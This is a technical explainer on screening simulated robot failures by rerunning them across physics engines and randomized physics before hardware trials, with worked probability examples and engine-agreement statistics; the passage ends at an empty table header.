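# Screening simulated robot failures across simulators and randomized physics before hardware trials

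## What screening a simulated robot failure involves

Engineers usually test a robot in simulation before they test it in a laboratory, because simulated runs are inexpensive and a simulated arm cannot break. They can also use software to search through many simulated situations for ones where the robot fails. This can produce thousands of failures, some of which would also happen on the real robot, while others occur only because of the simulator. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap, and *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) describes a research field that tries to close it.

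Screening sorts simulated failures before anyone uses the robot. It starts from *candidate failures*, which are situations in which the robot failed in the simulator used for the search and which nobody has yet tried on hardware. Engineers put each candidate through the *screen*, a further set of simulated runs with a different physics engine, friction, lighting and random numbers. They then use the robot to test the candidates that keep failing, and drop the rest. Whether screening is worth doing depends on how much more often the remaining candidates fail on the robot, and on how many real failures were dropped with the false ones.

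### The policy and its seed

A robot's *policy* is the program that takes in the current sensor readings and chooses the robot's next movements. The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) is typical of current designs. It is a vision-language-action model that takes in two camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction, and returns a chunk of 50 small movements. The robot carries out the first five, and then the policy runs again on new images.

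Policies of this kind generate each chunk by refining random noise in a handful of steps. The *policy seed* is the number that fixes the random draws. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) point out in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* that in one common scheme the starting noise is the only randomness in the policy. When they replaced the fresh noise with one well-chosen noise vector and left the rest of the policy unchanged, success on simulated tasks rose by as much as 79 percentage points. ACT, a widely used design, regresses towards an average motion according to *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), so the seed affects its output much less.

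### What the simulator computes

The *physics engine* is the part of a simulator that computes how bodies move and touch. MuJoCo, PhysX, Bullet and Drake are four examples. It works in very short time steps, 2 to 4 milliseconds in the benchmarks that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined, so that a single policy action spans tens of them. MuJoCo's *Computation* sets out what happens in each step. The engine works out where every body is, checks which bodies touch, computes the forces between them, and moves everything forward by one step. The equation underneath is

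M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

where M is the inertia of the bodies, a their acceleration, c the effect of gravity and rotation, τ the motor and other applied forces, and f the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into forces at the joints. Most of this is textbook mechanics. The hard part is f, and different engines approximate it differently.

Two kinds of parameters affect f, and the difference between them matters throughout screening. *Contact parameters* describe the touching surfaces. In PhysX, according to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, they include static friction (resistance to starting to slide), dynamic friction (resistance while sliding) and restitution (how much speed remains after a bounce), along with stiffness and damping for surfaces that deform. An engineer can estimate these at least roughly from a real object.

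A *solver setting* controls how the engine does its calculation and has no direct physical counterpart. One example is how many times per step the engine goes over the contacts to improve its answer. Another is the maximum depenetration velocity, which caps how fast the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. Epic Games' *Physics Settings in the Unreal Engine Project Settings* explains that, in Unreal Engine, a low cap keeps the simulation stable but leaves objects inside one another for longer. Solver settings can also have side effects. NVIDIA's *PhysX Configuration* describes an extra stabilisation pass, meant for large time steps, that corrupts the force readings of simulated contact sensors.

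The *renderer* takes the positions from the engine and draws the camera images that go to the policy. The shapes it draws can differ from the shapes the engine uses for collisions. MuJoCo, for example, renders a mesh in full but replaces it for collisions with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. If a mug is loaded as a single mesh, its collision shape fills in both the opening and the gap in the handle. A gripper that tries to hook a finger through the handle will always fail in that simulator, even though the gap is open on a real mug. This is a *simulator artifact*, a failure caused by the simulator's computation or modelling rather than by the policy. Building the mug from several convex pieces fixes the problem.

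### Why a search for failures also finds bad physics

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines a search for simulated failures in terms of a system to test, a space of possible situations, a fitness function that scores each run, and an oracle that turns the score into pass or fail. In its driving example, the situations are road shapes, the score is the farthest the car strays from the centre of its lane, and the oracle reports a failure once that distance exceeds a limit.

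The same method works for robot arms. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) begin with scenes as different as possible from those already tried. Once some runs have passed and some have failed, they train a small model to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. One version of their search then generates new scenes, partly around earlier failures, and picks the one with the best mix of predicted failure and novelty. They retrain the model after every run. Under this kind of search, the success rate of one policy, GR00T-N1.6, fell from 64.4% to 34.7%. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search over object shapes instead. They deform an object in many ways, run the policy on each version, keep the versions with the lowest success, and deform those again.

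These scores don't depend on why the run failed. A scene in which the physics engine flings the mug off the shelf scores as well as one in which the policy grips it badly. Worse, a search that samples near its earlier failures will return to the same engine fault and produce a cluster of candidates from it.

Optimisation is known to find flaws in simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many cases of simulated evolution exploiting physics bugs, and treats the exploits as a debugging aid. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a later case, in which agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo learned to push a ramp into a corner at a precise angle so that it went through the wall and out of their opponents' reach. Because these searches rewarded success, they found simulator errors that worked in the agents' favour. In *Auditing a Learned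 Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), walking policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulators they were trained in, but in all 80 episodes outside them. A search for failures instead tends to find simulator errors that put the policy at a disadvantage.

Restricting the search to physically plausible shapes, as Goel and colleagues do, helps a little by ruling out absurd objects, but a physics engine can still mishandle a plausible one. Some false candidates come from errors in the hand-written checker that a simulated benchmark uses to decide success. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, found 21 defects that made checkers reject a task the robot had done correctly and 40 that made them accept one it had not. Rerunning a candidate in a second physics engine will not catch such an error if the same checker scores both runs.

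### Why robot time is scarce

Without a screen, every candidate would have to be tried on the robot, and each trial takes human work. Someone has to put the scene back as it was, and even in most standardised real-robot benchmarks a person still does this before every run, according to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026). Someone often has to judge the result as well. Automation removes part of this work. *ScaleEvals* (2026) lets robots keep playing without resets, behind acrylic barriers that keep the objects within reach, and messages an operator when an arm has hardware trouble. But reproducing a candidate requires a specific starting scene, such as a mug two centimetres from a shelf edge with its handle to the left, and free play does not set that up.

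Failed trials also tend to take longer than successful ones and can create extra work for people. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded the time, joint travel (a stand-in for wear) and calls for human help that each attempt by a small home-built arm required. In a first session of eleven attempts, the successful ones took 18 to 40 seconds, while failures could run to the limit of about 48. The five failures took up 56% of the execution time. In later sessions, people spent extra time on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. Engineers expect trials of candidate failures to go this way, and some may also break objects such as mugs.

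Researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses at most 100. A hundred trials are enough to test ten candidate failures ten times each.

### A screen, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a search in simulation finds that a policy drops a mug placed two centimetres from the edge of a shelf. The gripper closes near the rim and lifts, and the mug slides out and falls. Is this failure worth an afternoon of testing on the real robot?

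**Rerun in the original engine.** The engineer keeps everything the same, including the policy seed, and runs the scene five times to catch a *flaky outcome*, a pass or fail result that changes when the same test runs again. MuJoCo guarantees identical results only within one version of the software on one type of machine, and even tiny numerical differences grow once bodies touch. Timing between the policy and the simulator can also vary. If the mug falls in only one of the five runs, the candidate is weak.

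The engineer rebuilds the shelf, mug and gripper in a second physics engine and reruns the policy there. An artifact of the first engine, like the false contact that Zhou and colleagues traced in PhysX, should disappear. A drop that persists in every simulator tried is a *simulator-agnostic failure*. The video of the rerun is worth watching, because a gripper that misses the mug altogether also fails the task but doesn't reproduce the drop. Sometimes the second simulator is a *digital twin*, built to copy one particular machine or place, but most screens have to use a general-purpose engine.

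The engineer tests a range of friction values and weights, because nobody knows the exact friction between the rubber fingertips and the mug's glaze. If the robot drops the mug only when friction is low, the result is hard to interpret. It may be a real weakness that the robot will show only if the real mug is slippery too. The engineer can also vary the solver settings. If changing only a solver setting makes the drop disappear, the drop is much more likely to be an artifact of the simulation, because the real robot has no such setting.

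**This step varies lighting and texture** while the physics stays fixed, so only the images change. VLATest, a testing tool described in *VoxelSBFL* (2026), varies lighting, camera position and the objects in the scene. If the robot drops an object only when one particular shadow is present, the failure may be due more to the renderer than to the grip.

**Varying the policy seed** shows whether the drop came from one unlucky noise sample. Each run uses the original scene but starts the policy from different noise.

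Suppose the runs come out like this:

| Step | Runs | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Original engine, nothing changed | 5 | 5 |
| Second engine | 5 | 4 |
| Friction and mass | 10 | 8 |
| Lighting and texture | 10 | 9 |
| Policy seed | 10 | 6 |
| All steps | 40 | 32 |

**Apply a pass rule.** The engineer now needs a rule for turning 32 drops in 40 runs into a decision. (To "pass" here means to fail often enough to earn a robot trial.) There are three rules in use, and on this mug they disagree:

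- *Fail in every run.* The mug survived eight runs, so the screen discards the candidate.
- *Fail in at least k of n runs.* With k = 30 and n = 40, the screen keeps it.
- *Fail at a rate above a threshold*, with a separate rate for each engine or each step. At a threshold of 70% the screen discards it, because the rate across seeds is only 60%. At 50% the screen keeps it.

Sorokin and colleagues use the rate rule. They rerun each failure five times in a simulator that was not used in the search, and compare the failure rate with a user-set threshold. They set the threshold at 100%, which makes the rule equivalent to the first one. The k-of-n rule has a different weakness, because it counts runs regardless of how much they differ. If the five reruns in the original engine are identical, the rule counts one piece of evidence five times. In general, a stricter rule lets through fewer artifacts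 but rejects more real failures.

Failures that persist across simulators and randomized physics are then tested on the real robot. An operator places a real mug two centimetres from a real edge and runs the policy, say ten times. The robot's results vary too. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* reports that a success rate from ten attempts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so the engineer should decide beforehand how many drops in ten will count as a real failure.

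### The four possible outcomes

Once "real" has a definition, each candidate ends up in one of four cells. The counts are invented, for a search that produced 100 candidates:

| | Fails on the robot | Does not fail on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen keeps it** | A: reproduced failure (24) | B: wasted robot trial (16) |
| **Screen discards it** | C: wrongly discarded failure (6) | D: correctly discarded candidate (54) |

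The *reproduction rate* is the share of candidates tried on hardware that also fail there. With the screen it is A / (A + B), here 24 of 40, or 60%. Without the screen, all 100 candidates would go to the robot and 30 would fail, or 30%, so the screen doubles the rate here. A *wrongly discarded failure* is one that the screen rejects but that would occur on the robot. The share of real failures lost this way is C / (A + C), here 6 of 30, or 20%.

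One of the two measures is harder to obtain than the other. A laboratory that trusts its screen runs only the candidates that pass on the robot, so it learns A and B but never C or D. A screen can therefore have an excellent reproduction rate while discarding most of the real failures, without anyone noticing.

A screen can miss real failures even when it uses more than one simulator. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a related error in smart homes, called false clearance, in which the simulator passes something that then fails in reality. The simulator cleared all 240 trials of switching lights, but a camera caught 42 brief failures. A second simulator never disagreed with the first on the cases that both covered. Switching lights is a different task from gripping objects, but screening robot failures across simulators also relies on the assumption that two simulators will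 not be wrong about the same case.

The direct way to measure C is to test some discarded candidates on the robot along with the kept ones. No published study appears to have done this for this kind of screen, so any estimate of what screening gains and loses has to rely on less direct evidence.

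## Calculation: how repeated checks change the share of real failures

Simple probability shows how the four outcomes depend on one another, even without measurements of all of them. A *check* is a single step of the screen, and a candidate passes it by failing again. The calculation uses the share of candidates that are real failures, the chance that a real failure passes a check, and the chance that an artifact passes it. The starting assumption is that real failures always reproduce on the robot and that all other candidates are artifacts, which never do.

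Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds are the number of real failures for each artifact, so 30 real failures among 100 candidates give odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. A check multiplies the number of real failures by the chance that a real failure passes, and the number of artifacts by the chance that an artifact passes. Dividing one by the other gives

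odds after = odds before × (chance a real failure passes / chance an artifact passes)

and the reproduction rate is odds / (1 + odds). The invented screen in the table of four outcomes kept 24 of 30 real failures and 16 of 70 artifacts, a ratio of 0.80 / 0.23, or 3.5. Multiplying 0.43 by 3.5 gives odds of 1.5, which matches the 60% reproduction rate.

The ratio measures how well a check separates real failures from artifacts, but not how many real failures remain. A check that passes 80% of real failures and 30% of artifacts has a ratio of 2.7. A check that passes 8% and 3% has the same ratio, although it discards 92% of real failures. For the first check, halving the share of artifacts that pass from 30% to 15% would double the ratio, while passing every real failure would raise it by only a quarter. An engineer who tunes a screen for its reproduction rate alone will therefore tend to make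 it stricter.

### An example with 200 candidates

Suppose a search produces 200 candidates, of which 80 are real failures and 120 are artifacts. Each check passes 80% of real failures and 30% of artifacts. Suppose also that the checks are independent within each group, so passing one does not change a real failure's or an artifact's chance of passing the next. The odds that a candidate is real start at 80 to 120, or 0.67, and each check multiplies them by 2.67. They rise to 1.78 after one check and 4.74 after two.

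| Checks | Real failures kept | Artifacts kept | Reproduction rate | Real failures discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 120 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 64 | 36 | 64% | 16 |
| 2 | 51 | 11 | 83% | 29 |
| 3 | 41 | 3 | 93% | 39 |
| 4 | 33 | 1 | 97% | 47 |

Four checks discard 47 of the 80 real failures. The fourth alone removes about two artifacts and eight real failures.

The rate after screening also depends heavily on the rate before it. If only 5% of the candidates were real, the same two checks would raise the rate to 27%, more than five times as high. If 90% were real, they would raise it only to 98%. Saying that a screen doubled the reproduction rate therefore means little without giving the rate before screening.

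### When screening pays

Whether the losses matter depends on how many candidates the engineer can try on the robot. The next table gives the expected number of real failures the engineer confirms by picking candidates at random from those the screen keeps and running one robot trial on each.

| Checks | 40 robot trials | 100 robot trials | 200 robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 40 | 80 |
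| 1 | 26 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 33 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 37 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

With 40 trials, two checks raise the number of confirmed failures from 16 to 33. With 200 trials, the engineer can try everything, so any screen only loses real failures. The engineer confirms all 80 without a screen, and four checks reduce that to 33. A single check breaks even at 160 trials, because it leaves 64 real failures to find, and 160 unscreened trials also find 64 at 0.4 per trial. By the same reasoning, the best number of checks is one for budgets between 80 and 160 trials, two between 50 and 80, and three between about 35 and 50.

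These losses come from discarding candidates. An engineer with trials left over can test the discarded candidates, starting with those that passed the most checks. When the screen is used to rank candidates in this way, its only drawback is the computer time it takes.

Requiring a candidate failure to reproduce in all four checks is also wasteful. A screen that keeps any candidate that reproduces in at least three of the four retains 66 real failures and 10 artifacts, a reproduction rate of 87%. That is 14 more real failures than a screen with two compulsory checks retains, with slightly fewer artifacts. The same arithmetic applies to reruns with new policy seeds, where requiring five failures in five runs discards many failures that occur most of the time.

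Real failures don't always reproduce, so suppose each one occurs in 70% of robot trials. With 40 trials, the number of real failures confirmed falls to 11 without screening and 23 with two checks, so screening still doubles the yield. With 200 trials and no screening, each candidate gets one trial, and the engineer confirms 56 of the 80 real failures. A single check leaves 100 candidates, so each can get two trials. A real failure has a 91% chance of occurring at least once in two trials, so the engineer confirms 58. At this budget, screening clearly reduced the number confirmed when failures always reproduced, but now it makes little difference.

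Robots also fail for reasons unrelated to the candidate. If the policy drops 30% of all mugs wherever they stand, artifacts will appear to reproduce in 30% of trials. The measured reproduction rate would be 46% without a screen and 63% after two checks. The screen still separates real failures from artifacts as well as before, but the measured improvement falls from a factor of 2.1 to 1.4. Hardware trials of a weak policy can therefore understate a screen's benefit unless someone also measures how often the policy fails in ordinary scenes.

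### When the checks share errors

These figures assume that the checks are independent, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. The ratio for a second check has to be calculated from the candidates that passed the first. If the second check makes the same errors as the first, every artifact and every real failure that passed once will pass again. The ratio is then 1, and the reproduction rate stays at 64% however many such checks the engineer adds.

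Partial overlap can be worse than complete overlap. Suppose the second check passes 70% of the artifacts that passed the first check and 80% of the real failures that did. It then raises the share of real failures from 64% to only 67%, and discards 13 real failures. If it passes more than 80% of those artifacts, it lowers the share.

A few artifacts shared across engines are enough to limit what a screen can achieve. Suppose 12 of the 120 artifacts come from a mug model with the wrong weight, which the engineer has loaded into every engine, and these 12 pass every check. Suppose the other 108 pass each check 22% of the time, so that the first check still keeps 36 artifacts in all. The reproduction rate is 64% after one check, 75% after two and 76% after three, but falls to 73% after four. It falls because almost all the remaining artifacts are the 12 that no check can remove, while each check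 still discards a fifth of the remaining real failures. Overlap among real failures has the opposite effect, because the screen loses fewer of them if those that pass one engine tend to pass the next.

Software engineers had the same problem with *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program separately and a vote among the outputs decides the answer. The method makes a system far more reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested 28th program. Six programs never failed, and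 each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the test statistic implies about 126 such inputs if failures had been independent.

The overlap was very uneven. One program failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from the other university each failed on all 71 as well, so neither would have helped catch its errors. Another program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine programs from the other university.

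Some of the overlap came from shared gaps in the students' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out one of the two cases. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. But the same mistake did not always produce the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited, but this mistake made their programs fail together on only eight inputs.

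Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, their response to proponents of the method, they explain that the experiment concerned only whether versions fail independently. A second program that shares some errors with the first can still catch others.

Programs written separately can clearly share errors, and developers of physics engines draw on the same mechanics textbooks. But the tenfold excess can't be used to estimate the size of this problem in physics engines, because an excess that large was possible only with programs that failed so rarely. If artifacts pass each check 30% of the time, complete overlap would raise the second check's pass rate, among artifacts that passed the first, from 30% to 100%, a factor of 3.3.

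Physics engines may share fewer errors than the students' programs did, because their developers chose different approximations of contact forces, while the students all aimed at the same exact answer. But Knight and Leveson used a specification that earlier work had already debugged, whereas a screen typically gives every engine the same robot model, mug mesh and estimated weight, and possibly nobody has debugged these inputs. Muratore et al., in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace the reality gap to physical phenomena the simulator omits, inaccurate parameters, and the numerical approximation of motion in discrete time steps. Two engines may well take their time steps differently, but if neither models how a rubber fingertip bends, or both have the wrong weight for the mug, a rerun in the second engine won't reveal the error. The 1986 experiment is good evidence against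 assuming independence, but finding out how much the engines agree requires measurements on the engines themselves.

It should be possible to measure the overlap. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for life-critical software, where failures have to be extraordinarily rare. But artifacts pass a check 30% of the time, so if robot trials identified a few dozen that had passed one check, rerunning them in another engine would give a rough estimate of the overlap.

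### What research on successful behaviour can contribute

Evolutionary roboticists, who develop robot controllers in simulation by mutation and selection, have long faced the opposite problem, in which controllers succeed only by exploiting features of the simulator. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed making those features too unreliable to exploit.

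Jakobi's method separates a simulation into a *base set*, the interactions between robot and world that the task depends on, and *implementation aspects*, which are included only because the program requires some value for them. The designer varies every implementation aspect widely between trials, so that a controller that depends on one cannot score well consistently. The base set varies only slightly, so that the controller learns to tolerate errors in the model. In a screen for robot failures, the engineer can treat friction as part of the base set and vary it within a plausible range, and treat a solver setting as an implementation aspect and vary it as far as the simulation stays stable.

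The simulations could be very crude. In one experiment, a small wheeled robot had to detect which side of a corridor a light was on, then turn to that side at a T-junction. The program simulated only separate corridors. When the robot reached the end of one, the program moved it to the middle of another, facing the wall, and randomized the sensor readings from the part of the wall behind it, where the real maze has an opening. The evolved controller completed all 60 trials in a real maze. In a second experiment, a camera-guided robot had to approach a triangle rather than a square under disco lighting. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the shapes in one arrangement and 97 of 100 with them swapped.

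Noise helps only if it changes between trials. Jakobi describes earlier controllers that evolved with extra noise always present, came to depend on it, and failed on the robot. Boeing and Braunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, got variation by using several simulators at once to produce controllers that could be transferred directly to a physical robot.

One small experiment tested behaviours on a robot whether or not they had passed a check in a second simulator, although these behaviours were simulated successes rather than failures. For *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2016), Eaton evolved kicking motions for the Nao humanoid robot in the V-REP simulator. Eaton picked ten motions that kicked well there, reran them in a second simulator, Webots, and then tried all ten on the robot. Five were stable in Webots, and four of those were stable on the robot.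 Of the other five, four made the robot unstable and one kicked the ball effectively but unsteadily.

If the unsteady kick counts as a failure, the check passed all four motions that worked on the robot and one of the six that didn't. The ratio of those pass rates is 6, and the check raised the success rate from 40% to 80%. If the kick counts as a success, the ratio is 4 and the success rate rose from 50% to 80%, but the check discarded one of the five good motions. Ten motions from a single evolutionary run can't settle much, and Eaton ran the robot more slowly than the simulations to protect it. Still, filling all four cells took little hardware time. The two simulators also probably shared an error, because one kick that worked in both was slightly unsteady at the end on the robot. Eaton suspects that the floor's friction didn't match the values used in either simulator.

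These arguments are less reliable for failures than for successes. In principle, a failure that persists while the simulator's arbitrary features change does not depend on those features. In practice, failing is much easier than succeeding, because a policy must get every stage of a task right to succeed but can fail through one mistake. Too much variation was a safe error in Jakobi's simulations, because no reliable controller evolved. In a failure screen, it makes the policy fail everywhere, so artifacts pass as easily as real failures. If heavy randomization makes the policy fail in 90% of all scenes, artifacts will pass about 90% of the time, and the ratio cannot exceed about 1.1. The engineer can detect this by applying the same variations to scenes that the policy normally handles. If the policy fails in those scenes about as often as in the candidates, the check cannot separate real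 failures from artifacts.

Discarding something real also matters less in evolution than in failure testing. Evolution has to find only one good controller, so it matters little if the method rejects others that would have worked. Jakobi accepts that a minimal simulation stops evolution from using real features that the designer left out. But an engineer testing a robot wants to know about every failure that could happen. Requiring a failure to persist across the whole range of friction would discard one that occurs only with slippery mugs.

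The *transferability approach* carries over better to failures. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) give each solution a score for how well its simulation matches reality, and learn to predict that score from a few trials on the robot. The optimizer can then avoid solutions for which the simulator is unreliable, even if they perform well in simulation. The score doesn't depend on whether a run succeeded or failed, so an engineer could also use it to rank candidate failures. In the odds formula, each candidate would then have its own starting odds instead of a shared 0.67.

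An optimizer looking for good walking or grasping will run its robot trials on promising behaviours, whereas candidate failures involve slips, collisions and awkward contacts. A score learned from smooth grasps may be of little use for judging candidate failures, so some trials have to test them, including ones that the simulator probably got wrong.

Testing a few discarded candidates only modestly reduces the number of real failures confirmed. In the 200-candidate example, two checks discard 138 candidates, of which 29 are real. An engineer with 40 robot trials could use 30 on candidates that passed and 10 on randomly chosen discarded ones. That would confirm about 27 real failures, including about two from the discarded group, compared with 33 if all 40 trials went to candidates that passed. Two failures in ten trials are statistically compatible with anything from 3% to 56% of the discarded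 candidates being real, so the engineer could detect a very bad screen but not distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

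## Bench measurements: how physics engines differ from each other and from real contact

The simplest way to compare physics engines is to test them without a policy. Researchers drop, slide or throw the same object in several engines and count how often the results differ. Some also record a real object doing the same thing, which reveals errors that several engines share.

### How the engines compute contact

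*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares simulators against three textbook rules for rigid bodies in contact. The Signorini condition forbids overlap and lets bodies push on each other only where the gap between them is zero. Coulomb's law limits the friction force to the coefficient of friction, μ, times the force pressing the surfaces together. Under the maximum dissipation principle, sliding friction acts in the direction that removes the most energy. Satisfying all three rules exactly is mathematically hard, so most engines relax at least one, and each relaxation causes its own artifacts.

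MuJoCo treats contact as a *soft constraint*. It lets bodies overlap but accelerates them apart roughly as a damped spring would, so the overlap disappears over several time steps. This is fast and always gives a unique answer. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026), this kind of softening also makes sliding objects lift off the surface and grasped objects slowly slip. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the gap under a sliding object as the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a step of 4 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 20 centimetres per second, the gap is 0.4 millimetres, which hardly matters for a mug. The slipping matters more, because a mug that slowly slips out of the gripper in MuJoCo might stay in a real one.

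PhysX uses *hard constraints*, which aim to remove an overlap at once, as far as the cap on depenetration velocity allows. If an object starts deep inside another, this can throw it out, as in the thin-wall ejections that Zhou and colleagues found. Coulomb's law sets the same friction limit in every direction, so the allowed forces form a cone, but PhysX simplifies the cone to a pyramid. In a four-sided pyramid, the limit is about 41% higher towards the corners than towards the middle of a side. Bullet also uses hard constraints. It works through the contacts one at a time and, according to Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, may stop after a fixed number of passes without reaching a consistent answer.

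Drake offers *compliant* contact, in which the force depends on the overlap itself. In the version that Acosta and colleagues tested, the force pushing two bodies apart is

f = k δ (1 + b v)

where δ is the depth of the overlap, v the speed at which it is growing, k the stiffness and b the damping. The force never falls below zero, because contacts can't pull. Drake also has a pressure-based model, which *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) lists under its usual name, hydroelastic contact. This model spreads the force over an area. A third Drake scheme belongs to the same family as MuJoCo's, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, so moving a candidate from MuJoCo to Drake may simply repeat the same approximation.

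These engines also share some assumptions. In ordinary use they treat bodies as rigid, so even when two bodies overlap in MuJoCo or Drake, neither body changes shape. They use Coulomb friction with a constant coefficient, although real friction varies across a surface. Most also apply contact forces at points, and a single point with friction doesn't resist twisting as a rubber fingertip does when it flattens against a mug.

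An early comparison is little help in choosing an engine. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) ran the same models in five engines and found that each did best on the kind of system it was designed for, MuJoCo on the robotics tests and the gaming engines on the gaming tests. The three had developed MuJoCo, and they measured numerical performance rather than agreement with real objects.

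### A drop test in four engines

In *RFW-W*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared engines on a much larger scale, to check a library of computer-generated 3D objects. They dropped 2,257 of the objects in PyBullet (Bullet's Python version), MuJoCo, Genesis (a newer simulator with its own solver) and Isaac Sim (NVIDIA's robot simulator, which uses PhysX). Every engine received the same estimated masses, friction values and collision shapes. Each object fell 15 times in each engine, from three heights between 5 and 30 centimetres and in five orientations. A drop passed if the object moved sideways no more than 5 centimetres (or a tenth of its size, if greater), turned no more than 8 degrees, and sank no more than 1 centimetre into the surface below. An object passed in an engine if at least half of its drops passed.

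All four engines gave the same result for 80.77% of the objects. Most of this agreement was on failures, because only 7.75% to 13.03% of objects passed in any one engine. An object that tips over fails this test even if the real object would too. A claw hammer, for instance, failed all 15 of its drops.

When one result is so common, engines will often agree by chance. *Kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

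Kappa measures how much two engines agree beyond chance, where chance is the agreement they would reach if each kept its own pass rate but passed objects at random. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. MuJoCo and Genesis agreed on 94.20% of the objects. Each passed about 13%, so chance alone would produce 77.6% agreement, and kappa is (94.2 − 77.6) / (100 − 77.6), or 0.741. PyBullet and Isaac Sim agreed on 87.90%, only 6.3 points less, but their kappa is 0.331. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, is 0.481 for all four engines, or about half of the possible improvement over chance.

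Engineers who screen failures instead need to know how many failures in the first engine disappear in the second. Weng and colleagues don't report this number, but their agreement rates and kappas are enough to calculate it. These statistics imply that 276 objects passed in PyBullet, 287 in MuJoCo, 294 in Genesis and 175 in Isaac Sim. Each row of the table below gives the share of failures found in one engine that would disappear in each of the others.

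| Search engine | Failures | Gone in PyBullet | Gone in MuJoCo | Gone in Genesis | Gone in Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet | 1,981 | – | 7.4% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| MuJoCo | 1,970 | 6.9% | – | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Genesis | 1,963 | 7.2% | 3.2% | – | 2.9% |
| Isaac Sim | 2,082 | 9.0% | 7.6% | 8.5% | – |

After a search in MuJoCo, a rerun in PyBullet would remove about twice as many failures as a rerun in Genesis, as their kappas suggest. A rerun in Isaac Sim would remove the fewest, even though Isaac Sim agrees with MuJoCo less often than Genesis does. This is because more objects fail in Isaac Sim overall. Of its 206 disagreements with MuJoCo, 159 are objects that passed in MuJoCo and failed in Isaac Sim, so they don't help screen MuJoCo's failures. A search in Isaac Sim followed by a rerun in MuJoCo would therefore remove a larger share of failures (7.6%) than the reverse order (2.4%).

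A second engine that removes more failures isn't necessarily better. Nobody dropped the real objects, so the 135 MuJoCo failures that disappear in PyBullet could be artifacts of MuJoCo or errors in PyBullet. PyBullet agrees least with the other engines on average, so it could be the most informative second engine or the least accurate.

The engines were much less consistent about objects that can land stably. They gave different results for 434 objects, and at most 89 passed in all four engines, because only 89 passed in both PyBullet and Isaac Sim. So at most 17% of the objects that passed in at least one engine passed in all four. Candidate failures near the boundary between passing and failing may be similarly sensitive to the choice of engine, whereas a grossly unstable object falls over in all of them.

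In a smaller experiment, Weng and colleagues also tested how errors in the object model affect the engines. They replaced the original mass distribution of 31 objects with that of a solid body. The average share of passing drops fell by 9.25 percentage points in both MuJoCo and Genesis and by 7.53 in Isaac Sim. If an engineer models a hollow mug as solid, all three engines are therefore likely to be wrong in the same direction.

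### Engines compared with measured motion

In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with real objects. They designed 22 families of simple experiments, such as a cube sliding down a slope, a bouncing ball, and a piece of cloth flung through the air. They recorded about 1,560 trials with motion-capture cameras and repeated each task 20 times. They measured the objects' properties separately, for example by timing blocks on an inclined plane to find their friction.

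They then reproduced 14 of the experiments in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, which used MuJoCo for the rigid bodies. They entered the measured properties and left every other setting at its default. To score a simulated motion, they calculated its distance from the average real motion and divided this by the typical distance of a single real trial from that average. A score of 1 means the simulation is about as far from the average as a typical real trial. They measured distance using position for rigid objects, curvature for cloth, and the area of small surface patches for foam.

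| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
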